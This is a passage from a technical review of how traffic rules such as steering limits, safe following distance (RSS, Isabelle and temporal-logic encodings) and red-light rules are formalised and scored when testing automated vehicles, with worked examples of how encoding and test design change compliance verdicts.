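Their results show why an assessor should ask for compliance rates by road condition. Before the additional training, the model's average score on the speed rule was 0.92, with each satisfied sample counted as 1 and each violation as −1, so it complied in 96% of the samples. If all the violations occurred on icy roads, then those roads made up only about 7% of the samples, and the overall rate would have concealed violations in more than half of the icy-road samples.

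Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, restrict steering where Dagda and colleagues restrict speed. Their program checks each command just before it reaches the car and, if necessary, replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies five safety rules. The steering rule is

s_max = max(A · L / (g_s · v²), s_floor)

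where A is the highest permitted sideways acceleration, L the distance between the axles, g_s a factor that converts the steering command into a wheel angle, and s_floor an amount of steering that the program always allows. The faster the car travels, the less it may steer, down to that floor.

In simulated scenes with unfamiliar objects and layouts, the program raised the share of routes that the car completed cleanly from 70.7% to 81.3%. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% to 3.0% of routes. But the car also drove more slowly, and infractions for low speed rose from 72.3% to 92.0%. All five rules were active together, and the paired scenes differed in objects but not in road friction, so these results do not show how well the steering rule works on a slippery road.

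The formula has no friction term, and A is the same on ice as on dry asphalt. Suppose A is 4 m/s². A car that takes the 50-metre bend at 13 m/s needs a sideways acceleration of 3.4 m/s², so the program allows the steering command. But if the friction coefficient is 0.3, the tyres can supply only 2.9 m/s², and the car slides.

Adding friction to the formula would not be enough. With A reduced to 2.9 m/s², the tightest curve the car could follow at 13 m/s would have a radius of about 57 metres, so it would run wide in the 50-metre bend. Its tyres would keep their grip, which satisfies a bound on slip, but the car would leave its lane and violate the course reading. To satisfy both, the ADS has to slow down before the bend, which requires an estimate of friction before the tyres reach the slippery surface.

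## Safe distance: assumptions about braking and reaction

The required following distance also depends on assumptions about braking. The German rule requires a gap long enough for a car to stop even if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. BGN, a German workplace accident insurer, calls this wording rather unspecific. By its figures, a car travelling at 100 km/h on a dry road with good tyres needs 130 metres to stop with normal braking and 80 metres with full emergency braking.

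Suppose that, at a given speed, a car travels 30 metres before its brakes act, then needs another 50 metres to stop in an emergency or 100 metres under normal braking. If the car in front makes an emergency stop and its brakes act immediately, a follower that brakes equally hard needs a gap of 30 metres, but one that brakes normally needs 80. The safe-distance rule does not specify which kind of braking to assume, nor the reaction time, the road surface or how quickly a driver must restore the gap after another car cuts in.

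Legal sources only partly settle what to assume about braking and reaction. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues found no fixed distance in German legal commentaries. The follower must be able to stop behind the leader in an unexpected emergency, which depends on the road surface, both cars' speeds and, for human drivers, the response time. Austria has a nearly identical rule (JUSLINE, *§ 18 StVO 1960*). Its Supreme Court held that a gap about as long as the reaction distance is normally enough, unless circumstances call for more (JUSLINE, *RS OGH 1967/3/16 11Os5/67*, 1967).

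### The stopping-distance formula

As in the fog example, a follower with speed v_f, reaction time t_r and deceleration b_f needs v_f · t_r + v_f² / (2b_f) to stop. A leader that travels at v_l and brakes at b_l needs v_l² / (2b_l). The follower comes to rest behind the leader if the gap is larger than

d = v_f · t_r + v_f² / (2b_f) − v_l² / (2b_l)

If both cars have the same speed and brake equally hard, the last two terms cancel and only the reaction distance remains. At 30 m/s (108 km/h) with a reaction time of one second, this distance is 30 metres. The Austrian court's standard therefore amounts to assuming equal braking. For a computer that reacts in 0.3 seconds, the same standard gives 9 metres, which the judges almost certainly did not intend in 1967.

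Road grip also cancels if it is the same for both cars, so the required gap is 30 metres on ice as well as on dry asphalt. If the leader brakes at 8 m/s² on a dry patch while the follower manages only 3 m/s² on ice, the follower needs 124 metres. A leader that runs into a stationary lorry stops much more abruptly than any brakes allow, and it is debatable whether "suddenly brakes" covers this. An encoder who wants to include this case can drop the leader's braking distance from the formula, which gives a required gap of 86 metres if the follower brakes at 8 m/s².

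### A machine-checked definition

A theorem prover is a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument. In 2016 Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, in *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, used one called Isabelle to turn the distance rule of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic into a condition that a computer can evaluate. They distinguished three situations by where the follower would stop:

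- If it stops short of the leader's present position, there is no collision.
- If it stops at or beyond the leader's stopping point, there must be a collision.
- If it stops between these points, the cars may still touch on the way.

An engineer could easily miss the last possibility, because the formula above compares only the final positions. Suppose the leader travels at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s², while the follower travels at 30 m/s, reacts instantly and brakes at 8 m/s². The leader stops after 50 metres and the follower after 56.25, so the formula requires a gap of 6.25 metres. With a gap of 10 metres, however, the follower hits the leader after 1.4 seconds, while both are still moving. For such cases the required gap is

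d = (v_f − v_l)² / (2(b_f − b_l))

which gives 12.5 metres here. Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff proved that their checker accepts a gap if and only if no collision occurs in the model.

The researchers assumed a reaction time of zero, reasoning that an autonomous vehicle reacts almost instantly. If both cars have the same speed and braking, the required distance is then also zero, so a car one metre behind another at 30 m/s counts as safe. This helps explain why 99.74% of 3.9 million data points from a Californian highway counted as safe. A version of the checker that allows for measurement error could confirm only 90.92% as safe at the largest error tested. The remaining cases are undecided, not violations, as with the paired encodings for "generally".

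Rizaldi and colleagues added a reaction time in 2017 and proved the extended checker correct too. They also used safe distance to define other terms in the German rules on overtaking. A driver must return to the right lane "as soon as possible", which they encoded as merging exactly when the gap to the overtaken car is safe. Their simulated car violated this rule because it stayed in the left lane after the gap had become safe, but it satisfied a weaker version that requires only a safe gap when the car merges. Under the stricter version, an assumption that relaxes the distance rule by reducing the safe distance also requires the car to return to the right lane earlier.

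### A temporal-logic rule with time to recover

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, combined German traffic law, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They first restated each rule in precise ordinary language, so that lawyers could check it, and then wrote the formula in metric temporal logic. Their distance rule is roughly:

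always (another car is ahead in the same lane, and it did not begin to cut in during the last 3 seconds ⇒ the gap is larger than d)

For several rules the paper cites a legal commentary that covers court practice. For the distance rule it cites only the statute and the convention, and the researchers chose the numbers themselves. They set the reaction time at 0.3 seconds, the follower's braking at 10 m/s² and the leader's at 10.5 m/s². At 30 m/s this gives

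d = 9 + 45 − 42.9 ≈ 11 metres

Above 100 km/h, German authorities normally ban drivers for one month if their gap in metres is less than three tenths of half the speedometer reading, according to Haufe's *Sicherheitsabstand*. At 108 km/h the threshold is 16.2 metres. A car that follows at 12 metres at that speed satisfies the encoding, but the same gap would normally get a human driver banned. The penalties depend on speed and distance, not on how fast the driver responds, which counts against a possible objection from manufacturers that they assume human reactions.

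Maierhofer and colleagues checked more than 2,500 vehicles, most of them in recordings of German motorways, and found that 62.92% complied with the distance rule. A vehicle in the German recordings failed if it was too close at any moment, whereas the Californian figure counts each tenth of a second separately, so comparing the two figures does not show that German drivers keep much shorter gaps than Californians.

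The three-second recovery time suits the short distance that the researchers chose. Suppose a car cuts in 8 metres ahead of an ADS, with both travelling at 30 m/s. Under their formula, the ADS has to slow down at only about 0.2 m/s² to restore the distance in three seconds. If the required gap is half the speedometer reading, it has to brake at 4.6 m/s² for the whole three seconds, which could endanger the traffic behind. An encoder who adopts a longer distance should therefore allow more time. Haufe reports that police videos of tailgating normally cover at least 300 to 400 metres, or 10 to 13 seconds at this speed. This is a standard of proof, not a permitted recovery time, but it suggests that the authorities pursue lasting shortfalls more than brief ones.

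The same section of German law restricts when a driver may brake, and Maierhofer and colleagues encoded that rule with the same safe distance. An ADS that is keeping the safe distance may not brake more than 2 m/s² harder than the car ahead. If it brakes at 3 m/s² while 20 metres behind a car moving at constant speed, it violates the braking rule when the safe distance is 11 metres. When the safe distance is 54 metres, it complies with the braking rule but is following too closely.

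The printed definition of unnecessary braking also contains a mistake. It has the form "if the car is slowing down, then …", so taken literally it counts every car that is not slowing down as braking unnecessarily, and nearly every driver violates the rule. Since 94.93% of the vehicles passed, the researchers' program presumably used a correct version.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules that researchers at the supplier Mobileye proposed in 2017. Hekmatnejad, Yaghoubi and colleagues (2019), in *Encoding and Monitoring Responsibility Sensitive Safety Rules for Automated Vehicles*, describe it as an attempt to formalise the "duty of care" in tort law. If every vehicle obeys the rules, their interactions are safe, and if an accident happens, the rules help to identify who was responsible.

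The RSS distance assumes the worst behaviour that its parameters allow. When the leader brakes, the follower may still be accelerating, and it continues to do so for the whole response time. It then brakes only moderately, while the leader brakes as hard as it can:

d = max(0, v_f ρ + aρ²/2 + (v_f + aρ)² / (2b_min) − v_l² / (2b_max))

where ρ is the response time, a the follower's highest acceleration, b_min the least braking it must achieve and b_max the hardest braking by the leader. Take 30 m/s for both cars, ρ = 1 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The follower covers 31 metres while responding and 128 metres while braking, and the leader covers 56.25 metres. The required gap is 102.75 metres. Of this, 30 metres is ordinary reaction distance, 16.5 metres comes from the acceleration and 56.25 metres from the difference in braking.

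The table compares this with three simpler rules when both cars travel at 30 m/s. German drivers learn to keep a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h, and many countries teach a gap of two seconds.

| Encoding | Assumptions | Required gap | Verdict at 58 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction distance | 1 s reaction, equal braking | 30 m | satisfied |
| Half the speedometer reading | None stated | 54 m | satisfied |
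| Two seconds | None stated | 60 m | violated |
| RSS | 1 s response while accelerating, then 4 m/s² against the leader's 8 m/s² | 103 m | violated |

A car that follows at 58 metres satisfies only two of the four encodings. Following at half the speedometer reading, with speed in km/h and distance in metres, gives a gap of 1.8 seconds at any speed. This is only 0.2 seconds shorter than the two-second rule requires, but the car in this drive meets the first rule and fails the second.

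For RSS, "violated" means only that the gap is shorter than the safe distance. Under the full rule, a short gap triggers a duty to respond. In the encoding by Hekmatnejad and colleagues, the follower has the response time to react and must then brake at b_min or harder. After a cut-in, the follower therefore has one second, not three, before it must brake, and the driver who cuts in must leave it enough space to respond. If an ADS is 58 metres behind a car that has just cut in, and the ADS brakes on time, it complies with the full rule even though it fails the distance test.

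The parameter values are not settled. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, which documents the company's RSS software, describes them as suggestions. It sets the response time at two seconds for human drivers and one second for the automated vehicle, to avoid being too restrictive. A response time of two seconds instead of one increases the gap in the table from 103 to 152 metres.

### What a proof establishes

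In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) proved that two cars in one lane do not collide if they follow RSS. They used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete computer decisions with continuous motion. For cars travelling in the same direction, the proof assumes that the gap is safe at the start and that the leader never brakes harder than b_max. The follower must never accelerate harder than a, and when the gap becomes too short, it must respond within ρ and brake at b_min or harder.

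The proof is by induction. At the start, the follower's stopping point lies behind the leader's. Strauss and Mitsch showed that no permitted decision can change this order, however often the cars accelerate and brake, and that this order rules out a collision. The result therefore covers every drive that satisfies the assumptions.

The proof does not establish that its assumptions are true. Suppose the leader has better tyres than expected and brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. A follower that started 103 metres behind and used all the freedom RSS allows would hit the leader at 34 km/h. The theorem would still be correct, because it assumes the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Strauss and Mitsch also derived monitors that check during a drive whether the cars behave as the model assumes. A monitor can detect that the leader is braking harder than assumed, but by then the gap may already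 be too short.

### A proved model and a simulator that disagree

Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, tested how well such a proof holds in a simulation. Their case study came with a written specification and a highway simulator in which a neural network controls whether the car brakes, holds its speed or accelerates. They modelled the specification for a single lane and proved that a controller that stays within certain limits never causes a collision, however long the trip. The proof allows the reaction time and braking force to vary within bounds.

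The simulator did not match the specification. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but for the networks supplied with the study, it lowered a target speed by 5 m/s. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore respond to "brake" by accelerating to 15 m/s. Because of this mismatch, the proof did not apply to those networks.

Prebet and colleagues then trained a network that controlled the brakes directly. The simulated cars ahead seldom braked hard, so the network had little chance to learn how to respond. When the researchers made the car ahead perform an emergency stop and limited the follower to the weakest braking the specification permits, the follower crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. When they added a program that replaced any command outside the proved limits, there were no crashes.

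They trained another network with frequent emergency stops, and it had no crashes in 1,000 test runs. An assessor who had seen only these runs would have had no reason to suspect a problem, but a verification tool found 11,059 groups of situations in which the network chose an unsafe action. Simulations that started from these situations produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 in traffic with emergency stops.

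In some of these simulations, the car crashed even when it braked fully, which the proof rules out. These crashes came from numerical error in the simulator, which moves the cars in small time steps, and they disappeared when the researchers made the steps smaller. In the simplest such method, each car keeps its old speed until the end of the step. With ten steps per second, this adds 1.5 metres to the stopping distance of a car at 30 m/s but only 0.5 metres for one at 10 m/s, so a faster follower can hit a slower leader that it would otherwise have narrowly missed.

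Prebet and colleagues treated the model as correct and the simulator as wrong because they had a specification that supported the model. They point out that such documentation is not always available. If a manufacturer submits both a proof and simulation results, an assessor needs to know that "brake" means the same thing in both, and that both use the same braking limits and the same behaviour for other cars.

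### Workable traffic or a guarantee

A common objection to worst-case parameters is that traffic could not function with them. If every car is 5 metres long and keeps the RSS gap of 103 metres at 30 m/s, a lane carries about 1,000 cars an hour. If the gap in metres is instead half the speed in km/h, which is 54 metres here, the lane carries about 1,830. Other drivers would also move into the long gaps. A car that enters the middle of a 103-metre gap leaves the ADS with about 49 metres, and the ADS must then brake at 4 m/s² although nothing dangerous has happened.

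Maierhofer and colleagues expect less of a problem because automated vehicles react faster than people and can therefore obey the rules without disrupting traffic. That is plausible for their own parameters, where both cars brake almost equally hard. Faster reactions would help much less with the RSS values in the table, where the following car brakes half as hard as the leader and would need 56 metres even if it responded instantly.

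One argument for the strict values is that milder ones no longer guarantee that the follower can avoid a collision. If the encoder assumes that the leader brakes at no more than 6 m/s², the required gap falls from 103 to 84 metres. But if the leader brakes at 8 m/s², the follower can hit it at 44 km/h. An authority might accept this if such braking is rare enough, but it would then be relying on an estimated probability instead of a proof.

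The reply holds only for assumptions about other vehicles. A manufacturer can control how hard its own car brakes. If it commits the ADS in the example to braking at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the required gap falls to 39 metres and the guarantee still holds, provided that the brakes and the road allow it. The drawback is harsher braking for the passengers and for whoever is behind. The better compromise is therefore to relax the parameters that the manufacturer can demonstrate on a test track and keep cautious values for the vehicle ahead.

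### Hazard scenarios in ISO 34502

The RSS distance can also determine which situations count as hazardous. ISO 34502, an international standard for testing automated driving, lists 24 traffic disturbances on highways, such as a dangerous cut-in or a slow vehicle ahead. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) encodes them in signal temporal logic. Each formula describes two or three vehicles that are at a safe distance for a short time and then enter danger through a particular manoeuvre. "Danger" means that two vehicles are closer than the RSS distance both lengthwise and sideways.

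The researchers chose parameters that roughly reproduce the rule that the gap in metres should be half the speedometer reading in km/h. They set the response time at 0.6 seconds, the acceleration at 5 m/s², and the braking at 6 m/s² for the follower and 8 m/s² for the leader. At 30 m/s this gives 53 metres, so the 58-metre gap that fails RSS in the table passes with these parameters. The match holds only when both cars travel at similar speeds. If the leader is doing 20 m/s, the RSS distance rises to 85 metres, while the speedometer rule still gives 54 metres.

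In recordings of German motorways, 99,656 pairs of cars came closer than the RSS safe distance, and for 32,398 of them the recording also showed a safe period beforehand. The formulas that followed the standard most literally matched 74.2% of these 32,398 cases. In the standard, "deceleration" means a difference in speed between the two vehicles, so a car that brakes while still travelling faster than the one behind does not count. Reimann and colleagues raised the share to 93.5% by adding actual braking and acceleration, then to 96.1% by relaxing the conditions on the vehicles' positions. These percentages measure how well the standard's descriptions cover situations that RSS classes as dangerous, not whether RSS identifies the situations that lead to crashes.

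The number of dangerous cut-ins rose from 4,091 to 9,364 under the relaxed definition, which includes cars that enter the lane behind the vehicle under test. An earlier study of the same recordings found 7,219 when it defined danger as a gap of less than two seconds, but only 144 when it required a time to collision of less than four seconds. A manufacturer that draws its cut-in tests from these recordings could therefore have 144 cases to choose from or more than 9,000, depending on the definition of danger.

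## How scoring, sampling and test design change the verdict

Even after lawyers and engineers agree on how to read a rule, including every term and threshold, two testers can reach different verdicts on the same vehicle if they choose different test drives, record them differently or combine the results differently.

### Rules whose condition never arises

Logicians say a trace satisfies an if-then rule vacuously when the rule's condition never arises. Suppose a manufacturer simulates 1,000 runs to test the rule "if a pedestrian is on the crossing, the car gives way". A pedestrian appears in only 40 runs, and the car fails to give way in 10 of them. The car satisfies the formula in 99% of all runs, but in only 75% of the runs that tested the rule.

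Some faulty formulas are true on every possible drive. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, asked people who knew temporal logic to translate requirements from ordinary language. One requirement was that at some time in the first 30 seconds, the speed goes above 100 and stays there for 20 seconds. A participant wrote:

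eventually within 30 s (speed > 100 ⇒ always for the next 20 s, speed > 100)

A parked car satisfies this formula, because the if-then part is true whenever the speed is 100 or less. A car that drives faster than 100 for the whole 30 seconds satisfies it too, so no drive can fail. The participant needed "and" instead of "⇒". Dokhanchi and colleagues developed algorithms that find such formulas before testing and detect traces that satisfy a rule only vacuously.

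In *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, Bacchiani (2026) rechecks successful runs after replacing the required response in the formula with something impossible. For the crossing rule, the changed formula forbids any pedestrian from being on the crossing. A run that still passes contained no pedestrian there, while a run that now fails had passed only because the car gave way. Bacchiani applied the check to programs that learn by trial and error in simple simulated tasks, but it needs only a trace and a formula, so it would also work for driving. The check cannot show why a condition never arose. A car that never overtakes satisfies every rule on overtaking, whether it had no opportunity to overtake or its software avoided the manoeuvre.

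Testers can reduce the problem by building scenes in which the rule matters. In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) tested compliance with 34 traffic signs in simulation. They found that randomly placed traffic rarely tests a sign, since there may be no cross traffic, or the speed limit may match the speed the car would choose anyway. For give-way signs, they therefore released a line of cars on the main road just as the tested car approached. For some prohibitions, they made the forbidden road the shortest way to the destination. Eight driving programs without explicit access to the sign rules obeyed the sign and reached the destination in only 2.9% to 9.0% of these runs.

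It also helps to confirm that each check can fail. In *ScenicRules* (2026), another set of simulated tests, every rule was violated in at least one scenario.

### Recordings that end too early

In the logic that Dokhanchi and colleagues use, every time window stops at the end of the recording, so the verdict can depend on when the recording ends. Suppose a car must return to the right-hand lane within ten seconds of passing another vehicle, and the recording ends after six seconds with the car still on the left. "Eventually within ten seconds" is then false, and the car violates the rule. With an "always" rule, the same convention can make a car pass. A car that must stand still for three seconds at a stop sign counts as compliant if the recording ends after it has stood still for one second.

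Discarding undecided cases can make violations look rarer than they are. Suppose a rule gives a car ten seconds to return to its lane after passing another vehicle, and the car is equally likely to pass at any moment in a 20-second recording. Half the time it returns after two seconds, and half the time it never returns. The recording shows a return if the car passes in the first 18 seconds, but it can establish a violation only if the car passes in the first 10. Violations therefore make up only 36% of the decided cases, although the true share is 50%. A tester can avoid this bias by counting only manoeuvres that begin at least ten seconds before the recording ends.

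If a car crashes halfway through a turn, nobody can tell whether it would have obeyed the sign. For this reason, Smirnova and colleagues count a run as successful only if the car obeys the sign and reaches its destination. One program they trained on rule-abiding drives violated a sign in 198 of 5,800 runs, a compliance rate of 96.6%. In another 1,430 runs it obeyed the sign but never arrived, so its joint score was 71.9%. A car cannot get a high joint score by standing still, but most of the failures counted are navigation errors or crashes, so the score is a poor measure of how often the car breaks the law.

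### Violations between two samples

Suppose a car drifts over a solid line for 0.3 seconds. A monitor that checks the car's position ten times a second will detect the violation, but one that checks twice a second will miss it 40% of the time. A manufacturer could therefore reduce its count of short violations by sampling less often.

Estimating a car's position between samples helps in some cases. Ishii (2026), in *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, tested whether the open-source driving software Autoware reaches the points on its planned path. At 10 m/s, a car moves 30 cm in 0.03 seconds, about the longest control step Ishii observed, while the smallest target area had a radius of 2.5 cm. The car could pass through the target between two samples and appear to have missed it. Ishii connected successive positions with straight lines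 and checked whether a line crossed the target. This method would not reveal the drift over the solid line, because a straight line between two samples inside the lane also stays inside the lane.

The results also depended on the position tolerance and the simulator. With a tolerance of 20 cm, the car reached the target and met all the other conditions in 83.9% of the analysed stretches in a simple simulator and 77.3% in a more detailed one. With a tolerance of 5 cm, the figures fell to 63.9% and 43.7%.

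### Comparing metres with metres per second

Many formulas combine predicates with different units, such as "always, the gap is at least 20 m and the speed is at most 25 m/s". The robustness of "and" is the smaller of the two margins, so the calculation compares metres with metres per second.

| | Smallest gap margin | Smallest speed margin | Robustness, speed in m/s | Robustness, speed in km/h |
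|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive 1 | 3 m | 1 m/s (3.6 km/h) | 1 | 3 |
| Drive 2 | 2 m | 4 m/s (14.4 km/h) | 2 | 2 |

Drive 1 appears closer to a violation if the engineer enters speed in metres per second, but Drive 2 does if the unit is kilometres per hour. Both drives comply either way, because changing units cannot make a positive margin negative. The ranking still matters, since test programs often use robustness to choose the next simulation. If one predicate always gives the smallest numbers, the search concentrates on it and may overlook violations of the other.

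The same problem appears in driving software. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) describes a planning program that penalises rule violations. It measures closeness to other road users in square metres and closeness to the road edge in metres. Being 1 metre too close to another vehicle, at 2 metres instead of 3, therefore gives a violation of 3² − 2² = 5, while being 1 metre too close to the road edge gives a violation of 1. The program then squares both numbers, so the penalty for the first error is 25 times the penalty for the second. The researchers acknowledge that the raw values are not comparable and suggest dividing each by its threshold.

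Dividing each margin by its threshold gives a robustness of 0.04 for Drive 1 and 0.10 for Drive 2 in the table, whatever the units. It also treats a margin of 10% of the required gap as equal to a margin of 10% of the speed limit, which is a judgement about risk. The division is impossible if the threshold is zero, as in a rule that forbids any intrusion beyond the road edge.

### Mistakes by other road users

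Like the proofs for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), many tests rely on assumptions about other road users. Engineers can write these into an assume-guarantee contract: if the surroundings always behave as assumed, the vehicle always complies. With φ for the assumption and ψ for the vehicle's duty, the formula is

(always φ) → (always ψ)

Molin, Aguilar and colleagues (2023), in *Specification-Guided Critical Scenario Identification for Automated Driving*, point out a flaw in contracts that bind the vehicle only if other road users always behave as assumed ("always φ"). A single lapse by another road user makes "always φ" false and the whole contract true, which excuses every fault by the vehicle during the drive, even one that happened before the lapse.

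They demonstrated this with two simulations of a car following another, assuming that the leader brakes at no more than 2 m/s². In one, the leader braked harder than that, and the follower then came closer than the RSS distance. In the other, the follower was already too close before the leader braked. Both simulations satisfy the contract, although the leader's braking caused the short gap only in the first. The refined contract is

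always ((φ has held throughout the last T seconds) → ψ)

where T is the longest time after a lapse for which it can still count as the cause of a fault. Under this definition, the second simulation violates the contract and the first satisfies it.

The verdict can depend on T. Suppose the leader brakes too hard from second 20 to second 21, and the follower is too close at second 5 and again at second 23.5. The contract excuses only the later fault if T = 3, and neither fault if T = 2. Even the refined contract excuses faults based only on timing. If ψ also included stopping at red lights, the leader's hard braking would excuse the follower for running a red light two seconds later. Writing a separate contract for each rule, with only the assumptions relevant to that rule, would avoid most such cases.

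Under the original form, the vehicle passes any simulation run in which the traffic breaks the assumptions, so more reckless traffic produces more passes. Molin and colleagues note that testers can instead detect and discard such runs.

### When to check, and what to assume

A test oracle is the procedure that decides whether a run has passed. Harper, Chance and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking*, built oracles from the UK Highway Code. Theirs consist of assertions, which are conditions that a database checks against recorded positions and speeds. There are four types:

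- An invariant must hold at every sample.
- An execution condition must hold at one reference moment, such as when the car crosses the centre line.
- A pre-condition concerns the time before that moment, for instance that the car has been indicating for five seconds before it leaves the motorway.
- A post-condition concerns the time after it, for instance that a car which starts indicating does then take the exit.

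Each assertion also needs a filter that limits it to the situations where it applies. Without one, a check for smooth braking would fail whenever the car has to accelerate.

Rule 162 of the Code requires drivers to make sure before overtaking that "the road is sufficiently clear ahead". Harper and colleagues encoded this as an execution condition on the distance to the oncoming vehicle when the car starts to cross the centre line. They calculated the necessary distance for three driving styles, because it depends on how briskly the car will overtake, which an outside tester may not know. In three simulated runs, the car took the same path around a parked vehicle, but the oncoming vehicle started from different places.

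| Run | Distance to oncoming vehicle | Relaxed style | Nominal style | Aggressive style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 76 m | fail | pass | pass |
| Near miss | 58 m | fail | fail | pass |
| Collision | 36 m | fail | fail | fail |

In the near miss, the vehicles came within a metre of each other, yet the run passes if the tester assumes an aggressive style. The car drove in roughly the nominal style, so the verdicts in the middle column are the appropriate ones. A tester who did not know this and cautiously assumed a relaxed style would have failed even the safe run.

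The verdict also depends on when the check is made. Harper and colleagues analysed a video in which a human driver began to overtake on an apparently clear road. About six seconds later, an oncoming car appeared from behind a dip and a bend, and the driver had to pull back. The checks on the oncoming car passed at the start and failed once it became visible, so an oracle that checked only the start would have reported a safe manoeuvre. The verdict also flipped back to "pass" for a few frames because of rain and the small image of the oncoming car. A program that counts each unbroken period of failure as a violation would have reported two violations instead of one.

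### Combining many runs

An authority deciding whether to certify a vehicle must combine the verdicts from many runs. Suppose two vehicles each complete 1,000 one-kilometre runs under a rule that forbids crossing the lane line.

| | Vehicle A | Vehicle B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a violation | 10 | 30 |
| Violations in each of those runs | 12 | 1 |
| Share of runs passed | 99% | 97% |
| Violations per kilometre | 0.12 | 0.03 |
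| Worst case: furthest over the line | 0.2 m | 1.1 m |

Vehicle A passes a larger share of runs and has a less severe worst case, but Vehicle B has a quarter as many violations per kilometre. The share of runs passed also depends on the length of a run. If the tester joins every ten runs into one, the shares could fall to 90% for A and 70% for B, even though neither vehicle has driven differently. The worst case tends to get worse as a vehicle drives more runs, so comparing worst cases is fair only when the vehicles have driven the same number of runs.

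Which tests are chosen affects all three measures. Molin and colleagues simulated 70 versions of an emergency-braking scenario with each of two methods. The first spread the settings evenly over the permitted range and found 2 critical runs. The second used an optimisation program to search for dangerous settings, based on the robustness of earlier runs, and found 11. If each critical run counts as a failure, the pass rate is 97% with the first method and 84% with the second. The search is better at finding weaknesses, but its pass rate does not estimate how often the system would fail in ordinary traffic.

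Many benchmarks combine safety, progress and comfort into one driving score, which can hide whether a vehicle obeys a particular rule. In tests by Smirnova and colleagues, CaRL had the highest conventional driving score of the eight programs without access to the sign rules, but the lowest rate of obeying the sign and reaching the destination. *DriveJudge* (2026) criticises weighted scores for treating every rule as equally relevant in every scene, even lane keeping when a car has to edge around an obstacle. It instead uses a vision-language model to select the rules that are relevant in each scene. An assessor would then have to check the model's selections too, because a violation doesn't affect the score if the model classes the rule as irrelevant.

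### Thresholds in a 25-rule evaluator

Hajieghrary and colleagues, most of whom work at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, compared their planning program with recorded human drives in 150 traffic scenarios. Their evaluator checks 25 rules ten times a second. A strictness parameter, κ, tightens some thresholds by multiplying required margins or dividing permitted tolerances.

| Rule | Violated when | κ = 1 | κ = 1.25 |
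|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | The car exceeds the limit by more than 1/κ m/s. | 3.6 km/h | 2.9 km/h |
| Following | The time gap is below 2κ s, or the time to collision is below 3κ s. | 2 s; 3 s | 2.5 s; 3.75 s |
| Passing a cyclist at 10 m/s | The clearance is below (1.5 + 0.05v)κ m. | 2 m | 2.5 m |
| Stop sign | The car is within 5 m and faster than 0.5 m/s. | no change | no change |
| Red light | The car is within 15 m and faster than 1 m/s. | no change | no change |

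The researchers set κ to 1.25 in all their tests and report no violation counts for other values. Under the rules' thresholds, a car that keeps a steady 2.2-second following gap complies if κ is 1 but violates the rule if κ is 1.25. The same is true of a car driving at 53.2 km/h under a limit of 50. Raising κ doesn't affect the rules for stop signs and red lights, so it also changes how strict the rules are relative to each other.

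Taken literally, the red-light condition makes a normal stop a violation. A car braking at 3 m/s² to stop at the light is still travelling at 34 km/h when it is 15 metres away. It violates the condition for the next 2.8 seconds, until it is 17 centimetres from its stopping point. The condition would have to depend on whether the car crosses the line, or at least on whether it can still stop before it.

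The evaluator calculates compliance as a share of all samples and counts those where a rule does not apply as compliant. A car could violate a rule every time it applied and still score 95% if the rule applied in only 5% of the samples. The planning program contains no term for stop signs, yet it scores 98.8% on the stop-sign rule. Hajieghrary and colleagues explain that such rules rarely apply in their scenarios, and they use the scores only to compare drivers in the same scenes. Two other rules, on turn signals and lane choice, are placeholders that no drive can violate.

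Another two rules compare the car with the recorded human driver instead of the law. "Path tracking" requires the car to be within 2.4 metres of where the human was at the same moment. "Route adherence" allows 4 metres and a difference in direction of 0.4 radians (23°). A car that copies a speeding human therefore satisfies both rules. A car that waits one second longer at a junction than the human, then follows the human's path at 10 m/s, is 10 metres behind and violates both without breaking any law.

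A replay of the human drive scores 100% on the path-tracking and route-adherence rules by definition. The planning program scored 10.7 points lower on path tracking and 9.5 points lower on route adherence, but only 0.04 points lower on average across sixteen safety and traffic rules. When the researchers varied the path-tracking threshold from 1 to 6 metres, the program's shortfall on that rule ranged from 26 points to 8.

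The choice of rules reversed the overall result. With all 25 rules in the average, the program did worse than the human in 44 scenarios and better in 32, counting differences of up to half a point as ties. With only the 16 safety and traffic rules, it did worse in 30 and better in 34. The second method favours the researchers' own program, but it measures lawful driving better because no law requires a car to imitate a particular human.

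Even the average over sixteen rules hides differences between them. The program scored 2.1 points lower than the human for staying on the drivable surface and 2.3 points lower for keeping to the speed limit. It made up for this mainly with better following distances and more clearance to the side. An approval authority needs the results for each rule separately, because it would be unlikely to accept a car that leaves the road more often in exchange for longer following distances.

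## Producing an encoding and checking it against the rule

A single ordinary stop at a traffic light shows that the red-light condition in the 25-rule evaluator is wrong. Most faulty encodings are harder to spot because they give sensible verdicts on nearly every drive. Following fixed steps helps engineers avoid some faults, and they can find others by comparing the encoding with a second encoding, examples that a lawyer has judged, or a plain-language version.

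### Writing an encoding by hand

Projects that formalise traffic rules differ in detail, but the work usually involves these steps:

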